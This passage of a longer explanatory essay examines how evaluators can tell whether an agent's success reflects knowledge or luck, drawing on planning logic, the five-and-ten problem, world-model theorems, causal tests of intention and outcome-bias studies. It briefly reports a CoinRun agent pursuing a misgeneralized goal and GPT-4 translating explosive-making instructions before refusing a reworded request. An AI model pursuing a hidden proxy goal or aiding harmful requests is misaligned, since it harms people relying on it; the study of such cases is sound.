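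Under Newell's principle, any action that leads to the goal is acceptable and none is best, and the same is true of a guarantee. But we use the principle to predict what an agent will do from what it knows, while someone judging an agent has to infer what it knew from what it did. An agent that knows where the food is and opens the other door violates the principle. A lucky guesser doesn't, because the principle doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't know whether either action will lead to the food. To deny the guesser credit, the evaluator has to add that an agent deserves credit for an action only if it knew the action would work. Newell did not claim this, and he regarded the whole description as an approximation that might cover only part of a system's behaviour.

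### Planning from every possible starting state

An agent that lacks information can sometimes still guarantee success. If it has time to open both doors, it can open the left one and then the right one, and it will find the food wherever it is. AI researchers call this conformant planning, which means finding one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every starting state the planner considers possible.

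McCarthy and Hayes came close to this idea when they tried to define what a machine "can" do. In one sense, a machine can achieve a goal if some fixed sequence of outputs achieves it whatever signals arrive from outside, even if the machine can't detect them. In another, its outputs may depend on the signals it receives. They did not know which definition was better.

The difference matters if the agent may open only one door, because no fixed choice then works from both starting states. But if the food is always under the lamp and the agent can see the lamp, the rule "open the door under the lamp" works from both. The theory then guarantees that this policy works, and the agent deserves credit for having it, whichever side the lamp is on that morning.

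Belle shows that the number of starting states depends on what the agent knows. With two facts, p and q, an agent that knows p is true and q is false has only one starting state to consider. An agent that knows only that at least one of them is true has three, and its plan has to work in all three. Belle calls this standard sceptical and contrasts it with a credulous one, under which a plan only has to work in one state that the agent considers possible. The credulous standard would not rule out lucky guesses, because there is always some possible state in which the guesser's door is the right one.

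### Knowing how

Whether a theory guarantees an action also depends on how one describes the action. "Opening the door that has the food behind it" leads to the food in every history, so even an empty theory guarantees it. But an agent that doesn't know where the food is can open that door only by luck.

McCarthy and Hayes discuss a similar case, in which a man cannot dial the President's secret telephone number because he doesn't know it, although he could dial those particular digits. They also give a rule that anyone who is at a key-operated safe and has a key that fits can open it. For a combination safe, the person must be at the safe and know the combination.

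Suppose the combination consists of three numbers from 0 to 99, which gives a million possibilities. Everybody knows that some combination opens the safe, but only a few people know which one. Logics of knowledge express the difference by changing the order of two phrases:

- The agent knows that there is a combination that opens the safe.
- There is a combination that the agent knows opens the safe.

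In Belle's logic, knowing that a particular combination opens a safe implies knowing that some combination does, but not the reverse. An agent at the two doors without a theory is like a person who knows only that the safe has a combination. It knows that there is food behind one of the doors but doesn't know which. The evaluator should therefore count only descriptions that the agent can act on directly, such as "open the left-hand door".

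An agent can also learn what it needs to know while carrying out a plan. In work on designing cooperating agents, Konolige (1981) argued that a planner must consider what it will know later in order to form plans it can execute. A woman who knows that the combination is on a slip of paper in a drawer can plan to read the slip and dial those numbers. She doesn't yet know the numbers, but she knows that she will know them by the time she reaches the safe. Her theory about the slip guarantees that this plan will work, and most people would agree that she knows how to open the safe.

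### The agent that acts from habit

An agent that opens the left-hand door from habit passes the test if the evaluator applies her own theory, because the definition of a guarantee includes only a theory, an action and some histories, not what led the agent to act. Newell deliberately left the same gap in his principle because he wanted an observer to be able to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing anything about its internal structure.

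The evaluator could require the agent itself to hold the theory. She then has to find out what the agent believes, and nothing obvious prevents her from attributing the true belief "the food is on the left" to an agent that merely has a habit. If she may choose any theory and goal that fit the agent's behaviour, the theorem of McGregor and colleagues implies that she can find such a pair for every deterministic agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) does not regard having a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a world model, because the policy could be a constant function that assigns the same action to every state, such as opening the left-hand door.

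McCarthy and Hayes had already noticed that for any single statement, one can easily construct an interpretation on which a machine believes it. They proposed judging an interpretation as a whole. The beliefs it assigns to the machine should be consistent and correct. The machine should form new beliefs that follow logically from its old ones, believe facts about its surroundings because of those facts, and do what it believes it should do. They thought that an interpretation meeting all these conditions would be remarkable, and that one could then reasonably speak of belief.

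The agent with the habit fails the question about its surroundings, since moving the food would not change the belief that the evaluator attributes to it. This result is useful, but she reached it by asking what would cause what, not by using the histories that satisfy a theory. The Missouri program is easier to judge because it acts only after checking a proof, and its designer can see which proof it checked. For most agents, showing that a reason produced a decision requires a different kind of test.

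### True theories held by luck

Suppose there is a red lamp over one door and a blue lamp over the other, and the food is always under the red one. An agent tosses a coin to decide which colour to believe in, and gets red. From then on, it acts every morning on a true theory that guarantees its choice will succeed. It meets every requirement so far, although it could just as easily have believed in the blue lamp. The agent was lucky in its choice of theory rather than its choice of door, and it now gets credit for that luck every day.

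The evaluator could demand that the agent have good grounds for its theory. Gettier's cases show that a belief can have good grounds and still be true only by accident. A more basic problem is that no amount of observation is enough if the grounds have to guarantee the theory. An agent may have found food under the red lamp on 99 mornings, but in some history consistent with those observations, the food is under the blue lamp on the hundredth. To guarantee that it finds the food that morning, the agent needs a general statement that it cannot deduce from what it has seen.

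Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar objection to agents that rely on proof. An agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumptions about how probable various observations are and whether its own memory is reliable, so Hibbard concludes that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. He is right that a proof cannot be more certain than its premises, but a proof does show which premises a decision depends on, which helps someone who wants to know whether the decision was lucky.

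### Inconsistent theories

No history satisfies the theory "the food is on the left and the food is not on the left". Any claim about all the histories that satisfy it is true, because there is no such history to make the claim false. So this theory guarantees opening the left-hand door, opening the right-hand door and going home.

An evaluator who requires the theory to be true in all the environment's histories avoids this problem, since an inconsistent theory is true in none of them. She could also require that at least one history satisfy the theory and contain the action. In an environment as small as the two-door example, she can check this by listing the histories. The risk is greater for an agent that acts on its own theory, because a theory with thousands of statements may contain a contradiction that the agent has not found.

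Hibbard describes a difficult version of the problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied in 2013. Their agents act only when they can prove that the action implies their goal, and one possible action is to build a successor. An agent has to prove that its successor's theory is consistent, because a successor with an inconsistent theory could prove that anything it did would reach the goal. But theorems by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb imply that the agent can prove this only if the successor's theory is weaker than its own, meaning that it proves only some of the same statements. A line of such agents, each building the next, would have weaker and weaker theories.

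Hibbard replies that the universe can hold only a finite amount of information, so agents don't need theories about infinite sets to reason about their actions. A theory of a fixed finite domain is consistent, and in principle one can settle every statement in it by checking all the cases. This works for the doors, but as Hibbard acknowledges, an agent in a large environment may not have the resources to find the proofs it needs. Finiteness also doesn't help an agent that has acquired contradictory beliefs, for example by reading two notices that put the food behind different doors.

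### The five-and-ten problem

A consistent theory can cause similar trouble if it describes the agent as well as the environment. Suppose T includes the statement "the agent will open the left-hand door". In no history that satisfies T does the agent open the right-hand door, so T guarantees that action too. T also implies both that the agent would starve if it opened the right-hand door and that it would become rich if it did. The evaluator can refuse to count a guarantee when no history contains the action. But an agent that is still deciding has to compare its options, and it cannot sensibly do so using T.

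*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes how an agent can make a bad choice for this reason. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and that of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise.

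We would expect it not to find such a proof. But consider the statement P, "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. If the agent could prove P, it would take the $5.
2. It would then get $5, so what P states about the $5 would be true.
3. It would not take the $10, so what P states about the $10 would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
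4. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this by going through the same steps.
5. Löb's theorem states that if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement.
6. So the agent can prove P. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no invalid inference, and P is true, so truth and valid reasoning are not enough for a good decision. The mistake is using P to compare the two choices, since the part about the $10 is true only because the agent won't take it.

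Some simple remedies don't work reliably. An agent that looks for short proofs first will take the $10 in this universe, because the proof that $10 is worth more than $5 is very short. But when the universe is harder to predict, the misleading proof may be shorter. Uncertainty often doesn't help either. An agent that is 95% sure of being in this situation can make the same mistake when reasoning about that possibility. In another example, an agent almost always takes the left path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to come with all the other effects of the damage, so it keeps going left. The paper describes occasionally trying each action as a more promising approach, since the agent can learn the real results if it faces similar choices often enough.

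Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) why the difficulty is easiest to see when everything is deterministic. A deterministic agent in a deterministic environment will take exactly one action. To say what another action would have led to, we have to imagine a deterministic part of the world doing something it does not do, and they thought nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to imagine this. They add that randomness does not help much, for the same reason as in the cosmic ray example.

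An evaluator can handle this in practice by leaving the agent's choice out of T. McCarthy and Hayes did something like this in 1969. To find out what one part of a deterministic machine can do, they disconnect its outputs and replace them with signals that they can set freely. In their example, a counter starts at 0, and the part connected to it adds 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step. The counter reads 2, then 3, then 4, and never reads 1. But the part can make it read 1, because the counter goes to 1 if one disconnects the part and sends a signal of 1 instead.

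In the door example, T should likewise describe what follows from opening each door, not which door the agent will open. Environments in Legg and Hutter's framework already work this way, since they respond to any sequence of actions. *Embedded Agency* calls agents in such frameworks "dualistic" and compares them to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller. It objects that real agents are part of the world and made of the same material as everything else.

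That is a serious problem for someone designing an agent that reasons about itself. It is usually a smaller one for someone judging a mouse or a chess program, who can tell well enough where the animal or the program ends. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Martian who treats all the heads in a room as one component and all the bodies as another. They argue that the ordinary division into people is better because heads interact more closely with their own bodies than with other heads. The line between agent and environment is harder to draw when the environment contains copies of the agent or something that predicts it. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the contents of the opaque box depend on how the player chooses, so a theory that omits the player's choice is missing something important about the box.

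### Certainty and near-certainty

Almost no real decision is certain to succeed. No theory that is true in all histories guarantees that the pedestrian's crossing or the poker player's bet will succeed. If the player's goal is to lose no more money on this hand, folding is the only decision guaranteed to achieve it, and a player who always folded would have a perfect record. Hibbard points out that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. In his view, logical certainty comes with "a degree of inefficiency that prevents intelligent behavior".

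An evaluator could relax the standard and accept actions that succeed with a probability of at least 99%. This is reasonable for a single decision, but an evaluator who applies it to each step of a plan may approve a plan that will probably fail. If every step is certain to succeed, so is the whole plan. But if each of 100 independent steps succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance that they all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the whole plan to have a 99% chance, each step would need about a 99.99% chance. Similarly, if the theory consists of 100 independent statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is about 37%.

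She could apply the 99% threshold to the plan as a whole, but she would then have to calculate the plan's probability of success, which for a yes-or-no goal is its expected performance. The threshold also treats a plan with a 98% chance of success the same as one with a 2% chance. If the food is on the left with probability 0.9, neither door reaches 99%, so an agent that makes the best possible choice would get no credit.

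An evaluator could also ask whether an agent's theory guarantees that its action has the best expected performance, rather than that it will succeed. Hibbard describes a program with a similar requirement, Jürgen Schmidhuber's hypothetical Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the new version has a higher expected reward than continuing to search. Under this test, theories would have to include statements about probability, which are true or false of an environment, not of a single history. The poker player passes if her theory makes the 46 cards equally likely, because it then guarantees that staying in is better on average than folding. But the evaluator introduced theories to avoid assigning probabilities to the cards, and now needs those probabilities to state the theory.

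## Whether wider testing or causal tests can exclude bad reasons

The agent with the itching hand never goes hungry because the food never moves. A tester who suspects that the agent's reason is bad can move the food and see whether the agent follows it.

Suppose she tosses a coin each morning and puts the food and the red lamp on the left if it lands heads, or on the right if it lands tails. The agent that opens the left-hand door from habit, which passed when the evaluator judged it by her own theory, fails the first time the coin lands tails. So does the agent with the itching hand, if the itch stays on the left. If the itch changes hands at random, that agent chooses correctly about half the time and passes ten mornings in a row about once in 1,024 tries. Agents that follow the lamp or the smell pass every time.

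Not knowing which cue to suspect makes the tester's job only slightly harder. Even with 1,000 unrelated cues, the chance that any of them has matched the food on all 20 mornings is only about 0.1%. But this only works for cues that vary independently of the food. The lamp moves with the food, so however many mornings she tests, she can't tell whether an agent follows the lamp or the smell. To find out, she has to move the lamp and leave the food where it is.

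*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a real case of this kind. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of each level and avoids enemies to collect a coin, which is normally at the right end. Researchers trained an agent on these levels and then put the coin elsewhere. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, even when the coin was directly in front of it. Another agent, trained with the coin in many different places, went to the coin wherever it was. On the original levels, nobody could have told from the results that the first agent was not after the coin.

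Wider testing exposes a bad reason only if the tests include a case where the reason leads to failure. Moving the coin was such a case, but somebody had to think of it. Changing the numbers on the notices in the corridor would never expose the agent whose two errors always cancel.

### Success at many goals

A tester can also vary the goals and leave the environment alone. *General agents contain world models*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, proves that an agent which succeeds at enough different goals in one environment must have an accurate model of that environment encoded in its policy. The theorem makes these assumptions:

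- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and it doesn't change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions.
- The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as one of its inputs, so that a tester can give the same agent different goals.

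The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent. It doesn't assume that the agent is rational, or anything about how it works or was trained.

In the simplest goals, the agent has to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. These goals can be combined in sequence, and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. "Clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3. A goal can also allow alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine or finds an engineer.

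The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to a depth of n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any policy could achieve. If the best policy gets the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the robot's policy must do so at least 72% of the time. Because the standard applies to the probability of success, a lucky run cannot help the agent meet it.

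### Recovering probabilities from choices

Suppose a green button puts food behind the left-hand door with probability 0.9 and behind the right-hand door otherwise, and a white button clears the food away. A tester who doesn't know the 0.9 can work it out by giving a competent agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Press the green button first. Then, in ten further trials of the green button, get food on the left at most k times.
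- Press the white button first. Then, in ten further trials of the green button, get food on the left more than k times.

The agent can't influence where the food goes in the ten trials. All it can do is pick the more probable alternative, and its first action shows which one it has picked. The tester repeats the question with different values of k:

| k | Probability of at most k | Probability of more than k | Better first action |
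|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | White |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | White |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | Green |

An agent with a failure rate of at most 10% has to choose the better action every time. At k = 9, for example, pressing the white button would give it at most a 0.35 chance of success, but it needs at least 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59. It therefore switches from white to green at 9 out of 10, and the tester estimates the probability as 0.9. She doesn't have to run the ten trials, because she only needs the agent's first action. She can build a complete model of the environment by doing the same for every state, action and result.

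The estimate is not always this good. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten trials correspond to a depth of 21, because each trial takes two sub-goals and the first action adds one more. With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.18/18), or 0.1. With 1,000 trials, it is at most 0.01. Even an agent with a very high failure rate must contain an accurate model if its failure rate is no higher on deep enough goals.

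In a deterministic environment, every p is 0 or 1, so the bound is zero. Any failure rate below 100% is then enough to recover the model exactly, because an agent that always keeps some chance of success never picks an impossible alternative when a possible one is available. This is an advantage of restricting a definition of intelligence to deterministic environments, but only if the agent can pursue many goals.

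The bound is much weaker for rare events. For a result with a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent with a failure rate of 10% over 100 trials could be wrong by 0.0033, more than three times the probability. It could treat the result as impossible and still meet the standard, just as a pedestrian can be competent without knowing that cargo doors fall off aircraft.

The theorem is also uninformative about goals with a depth of 1. The paper proves separately that an agent's policy can be optimal for every goal that must be reached immediately after the first action, yet reveal nothing about the probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best. For example, if all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were. Finding food by opening one door on one morning is a goal of this kind, so the theorem does not apply to the original case of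 the itching hand.

The researchers tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every level of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, with goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. This shows that the procedure can tolerate some incompetence. But the agents already had explicit world models and planned with them, although the procedure used only their choices, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents built without a world model acquire one.

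### Random policies, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and to agents that cannot see the full state of the environment.

An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two alternatives reveals nothing about the probabilities, yet it can succeed at least half as often as the best agent. For random policies, the failure rate therefore has to be below 50%. To find the value of k at which the agent becomes more likely to press the green button than the white one, the tester has to know the agent's probabilities or ask each question many times. The guarantee is also weaker than for a deterministic agent. With a failure rate of 10%, the error in the button example could be as high as 0.27 after ten trials, compared with 0.1 for a deterministic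 agent. After 1,000 trials the two bounds are close, at 0.014 and 0.01.

The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first action, the agent can do no better than press buttons at random, which will eventually complete its trials because it has unlimited time. It needs knowledge only to choose between the alternatives. Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that couldn't tell the states apart could be optimal without knowing the probabilities. The theorem might also fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly.

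An agent like this could hardly have discovered the 0.9 by watching where the food went. The 2025 paper describes competent agents as having "learned" a model, but the proofs concern only what the policy contains. A programmer could have put the information there, or it could be there by luck, like the true theory that an agent adopted by tossing a coin.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the button example, the two alternatives together cover all 1,024 possible sequences of ten results, but a tester can learn a lot by comparing just two sequences. An optimal agent would rather bet on food appearing on the left 21 times in a row (probability 0.109) than on it appearing on the right once (0.1), but would rather bet on the single appearance on the right than on 22 in a row on the left (0.098). These two choices alone show that p is between 0.897 and 0.901. For deterministic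 policies, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

This extends the theorem to more agents, since they have to be good at far fewer goals. But real agents are usually good at some things and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions based only on the current state and the goal, without memory of earlier states, no limit below 100% on its failure rate holds at every depth. They therefore examine an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals for which the best possible success rate depends only on that transition.

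Their procedure requires the true probability as an input, so it can't discover that probability, but it can check what an agent knows about a part of the environment that the tester already understands. A tester looking for bad reasons can still use it by concentrating on the few steps that success depends on, such as logging in to a website before buying something. Lu and colleagues note that an agent can often succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever is irrelevant to its task.

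### A world model in a lookup table

Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers apply the term "world model" to everything from learned simulators to systems that generate observations and actions together. The theorems use the term in a very weak sense, in which an agent contains a world model if somebody can calculate good estimates of the environment's probabilities from the agent's policy.

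By that standard, Block's lookup table can contain one. For the questions about the two buttons, a table needs only eleven lines, one for each value of k from 0 to 10. The first nine lines give the answer "white" and the last two give "green". The tester's procedure gets 0.9 from this table, just as it does from an agent that calculates the odds. Yet the table doesn't contain the number 0.9 and never compares two probabilities. The same would be true of the enormous table needed to cover every goal and every history.

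*General agents contain world models* states that its theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, but "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The theorem also supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. No theorem about policies alone could establish either, because a lookup table and a reasoning agent can have the same policy.

The theorem does limit how wrong a broadly competent agent can be. If an agent thought the green button usually put the food on the right, and acted on that belief, it would fail at many of the goals. But it could hold the false belief and still succeed if a second error cancelled the first. For example, it might believe the food goes to the right nine times in ten, and also read "left" in its instructions as "right". It would then make every choice correctly, and the tester would recover the true probability from its policy.

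The tester can also use the procedure to look for false beliefs by changing one assumption. She assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, whether or not the model is true, instead of assuming that it is competent in the actual environment. The procedure then returns the agent's model. If the agent switched from white to green at k = 3, for example, the tester would conclude that it expects food on the left about three times in ten. This could be very useful, but it assumes that the agent acts on a model, and a table with "green" from the fourth line onwards would give the same result.

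Success at many goals also doesn't show that an agent knows which things cause which. An agent can know exactly what the lever beside the doors does to the lamp and the food, and use it for any goal, without knowing whether the food depends on the lamp or the lamp on the food. This matters if somebody else moves the lamp alone. *General agents contain world models* contrasts its theorem with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Changing the environment can therefore reveal more about an agent's understanding than changing its goals.

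### Intention as a causal test

Ward and colleagues use changes of this kind to define the reasons for an action. Under their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth $50,000 to Bob, the garage is worth $20,000 to him, and he doesn't care about the car.

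| What is guaranteed in any case | Bob's gain from burning the garage | Bob's gain from leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30,000 | $0 |
| The insurance payment | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| The destruction of Alice's car | $30,000 | $0 |

If Bob were going to get the payment anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

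The formal version uses a structural causal influence model. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which some variables are the agent's decisions and others are its utility, meaning whatever it is trying to increase. Each variable other than a decision has a function that gives its value from its causes and a random input. A choice of all the random inputs is called a setting, and once the setting and the policy are fixed, so is everything else. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y in the settings W if, for some alternative policy π′,

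expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when the outcomes Y in the settings W stay as they are under π,

and no smaller set of outcomes or settings would do. Here π is the policy that the agent actually follows. The requirement that the sets be as small as possible excludes side effects, such as the damage to the car. It also excludes outcomes that would have happened whatever the agent did.

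The diagram represents the agent's own beliefs, so the definition rules out some kinds of luck. Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car out of nervousness, and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He gets what he wanted through his own action, but he didn't intend to get it that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. However, the definition doesn't rule out lucky guesses. An agent that correctly guesses which door the food is behind does intend to eat, because an intended outcome has to be foreseeable but doesn't have to be likely.

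### What the tester needs

Testers can rarely inspect an agent's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition based on behaviour. The tester changes the environment so that an outcome is guaranteed. If the agent then changes its policy, it intended the outcome. In CoinRun, researchers put the coin right in front of the first agent, so that getting it was practically guaranteed. The agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. The agent trained with the coin in many places did stop heading for the end.

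To run this test, the tester must be able to change one outcome at a time and observe the agent with and without the change. She also needs a causal diagram that matches the agent's own, but she doesn't need access to the agent's internal workings or knowledge of its utility. In principle, she should check every possible combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues admit is infeasible. The two definitions are equivalent if the agent chooses an optimal policy after every possible change and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Real agents meet these conditions approximately at best.

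In one test, a user asked GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The added sentence may have made the model recognize what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

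At the two doors, the tester can let the agent see her put food behind both, and place the right-hand door slightly nearer. An agent that had been opening the left-hand door in order to eat will now open the right-hand one. The agent has to see the food, because what matters is what it expects. If she hid the extra meal, a hungry agent would go on opening the left-hand door, and she would wrongly conclude that it wasn't looking for food. She can then change the possible cues as well:

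| Agent that has been opening the left-hand door | Visible food behind both doors, right-hand door nearer | Lamp and food moved to the right | Right hand made to itch instead, food still on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the lamp | Changes door | Changes door | Stays |
| Follows the itch | Changes door | Stays | Changes door |
| Acts from habit | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Only the change in the first column tests intention. It distinguishes the agent with the habit from the other two, which both open the door to get food. It doesn't distinguish the agent that relies on the lamp from the one that relies on the itch, because an agent can want the food just as much whether its reason for expecting food on the left is good or bad. The other two changes show which cue each agent relies on.

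The tester cannot tell from these changes whether the agent's reason is sound. Suppose the keeper pricked the agent's hand each morning on the side where he had put the food. The itch would then be an excellent guide to the food, but an agent that followed it would respond to all three changes just as it does when the itch is irrelevant. To call the itch irrelevant, the tester has to know that the food has no effect on it, which is a fact about the environment. She needs a causal test to find out which reason the agent acted on, and then a true theory of the doors to judge that reason.

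A large enough lookup table would pass all these tests, since it could include lines for every change that the tester might make. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition can attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. To tell the table from an agent that calculates, the tester has to change something inside the system. Suppose she finds where the button agent stores the probability 0.9 and replaces it with 0.3. If the agent calculates its choices from that number, it will switch from white to green at k = 3, so six of its eleven answers will change at once. To make the same changes in the table, she would have to rewrite six separate lines.

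Researchers already do something similar with neural networks, as *General agents contain world models* describes. They look for patterns of activity that represent features of the environment, such as the positions of pieces on a board, then alter those patterns and check that the network acts as if the board had changed. The paper cautions that using this behaviour to prove that a network has a world model may be circular, because it comes close to assuming a causal model from the start.

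Changing intermediate steps can also expose an invalid inference that never affects the result. The agent whose two errors cancel writes x = 4 − 3 as an intermediate line. If the tester corrects this line to x = 4 + 3, the agent subtracts and goes to door 1 instead of door 7.

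## How people and tests credit lucky or badly reasoned success

Most people who judge an agent can't change its surroundings or anything inside it, so they judge it by what it does and how things turn out. Psychologists have measured how much credit people give for luck, and the amount depends on who is judging and what the researchers ask.

### Mice in a maze

Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome or Strategy?*, showed people animations of a mouse looking for a treat in a maze and asked them to rate its intelligence from 1 to 5. In the animations, the mouse knew the layout of the maze but not where the treat was. The treat could be anywhere, so a sensible mouse would start with rooms that were large or close by.

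A computer generated the mice's movements, and the researchers gave some mice faults, such as occasionally moving inefficiently or forgetting where they had already looked. To imitate luck, they gave some mice correct information about the treat's location, so that these mice reached it sooner than they would have by searching sensibly.

In the first experiment, 12 people at the University of Waterloo watched 30 films, and the mouse found the treat in all of them. These people gave almost no extra credit for good luck. Mice that searched sensibly got an average rating of 4.7 if they came across the treat quickly and 4.6 if they had to search the whole maze first. Mice that took a lucky shortcut got a lower average rating, 3.9.

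The second experiment used 30 people recruited online and 40 films, about half of which stopped after the mouse had chosen a room but before it found the treat. This time, lucky mice did about as well as sensible ones on average. But the average concealed two kinds of judge. A statistical clustering method put 19 people in a group that rated the mouse's strategy and the other 11 in a group that rated the outcome:

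| What the mouse did | Strategy group | Outcome group |
|---|---|---|
| Searched sensibly and found the treat quickly | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Searched sensibly and found the treat late | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Took a lucky shortcut to the treat | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Chose a sensible room, film stopped | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Chose a poor room, film stopped | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Wandered about and forgot where it had been | 1.1 | 1.3 |

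The outcome group rated the lucky shortcut as highly as the sensible search that ended quickly, and gave neutral ratings when they couldn't see how the search ended. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone how they had decided. A typical answer from someone who judged by outcome was "Based on how long it took for the rat to find the treat". Two raters read the answers independently and agreed that eight people had judged by outcome, all of them in the outcome group.

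Kryven and colleagues suggest two reasons why someone might credit a lucky mouse. The observer may believe that the world is just, so whoever does well must have deserved it, or may suspect a hidden skill, such as a good sense of smell. Suspecting a hidden skill can be sound reasoning. Suppose there are eight equally likely rooms, one mouse in ten can smell the treat, and the others guess. If a mouse goes straight to the right room, the chance that it can smell the treat rises from 10% to about 47%. In this experiment the suspicion was correct in a way, because the lucky mice had information that the others lacked.

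The study had only 42 participants, and every mouse in it found the treat, some faster than others. It therefore can't show how people would rate a sensible mouse that never found the treat. It does show that people don't all mean quite the same thing by "intelligent", even when judging a cartoon mouse. The same four researchers returned to the subject in a 2021 journal article, *Plans or Outcomes*.

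### Judging the program

An observer who can see how an agent makes its choices doesn't have to guess about hidden skills. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, gave people this information by teaching them a simple programming language made of coloured blocks, with commands such as "move forward" and "if path to left". About 60% of the participants had never programmed, but they answered about 95% of the check questions correctly.

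The participants then watched pairs of robots in the same maze, with each robot's program shown beside it, and chose "the better program". The two programs in each pair differed mainly in one respect: how quickly the robot reached the goal, how long the program was, or how many other mazes it could solve. In a straight corridor, for example, a program that can only move the robot straight ahead works just as well as one that can also turn corners.

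| How the preferred program differed | First experiment (198 people) | Second experiment (323 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 96% | 88% |
| Shorter | 89% | 66% |
| Able to solve more mazes | 62% | 62% |

The last row matters most because the robots in those pairs did the same thing in the maze that people saw. A 62% majority is not large, since choosing at random would average 50%. But some participants in the second experiment were asked instead to choose the program that would solve more mazes, and only 63% of them picked the right one. So people may care about generality more than the 62% suggests, but find it hard to recognize.

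If people chose the better program by estimating how many mazes it could solve, the two sets of instructions should have led to similar choices for the same pairs. Bigelow and Ullman expected this but found no significant correlation. They suggest that people may have been estimating something else, such as whether the program could handle more complicated mazes.

Bigelow and Ullman took their question from Block's lookup-table argument and concluded that people care about the algorithm as well as the behaviour. This supports Block less than it might seem to, because two programs that do the same thing in one maze but not in others have different policies, so Legg and Hutter would also rate the more general one higher. The preference for shorter programs comes closer to Block's view, since the programs in those pairs could solve about the same share of mazes. But someone might prefer a shorter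 program because it is tidier, and Bigelow and Ullman asked which program was better, not which was more intelligent.

### Outcome bias

An observer who knows everything the decision maker knew can't justify crediting luck by suspecting a hidden skill. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates read descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including how each one turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. They rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them.

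The first study included pairs of medical decisions that differed only in whether the treatment worked. The same students rated both versions, so they had a good chance to notice that the decision was identical. Still, almost half rated the decision higher when the treatment had worked. Most of the rest rated both the same, and a handful rated the successful one lower. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists one attempt to repeat this study, a successful one that Aiyer and colleagues published in 2023.

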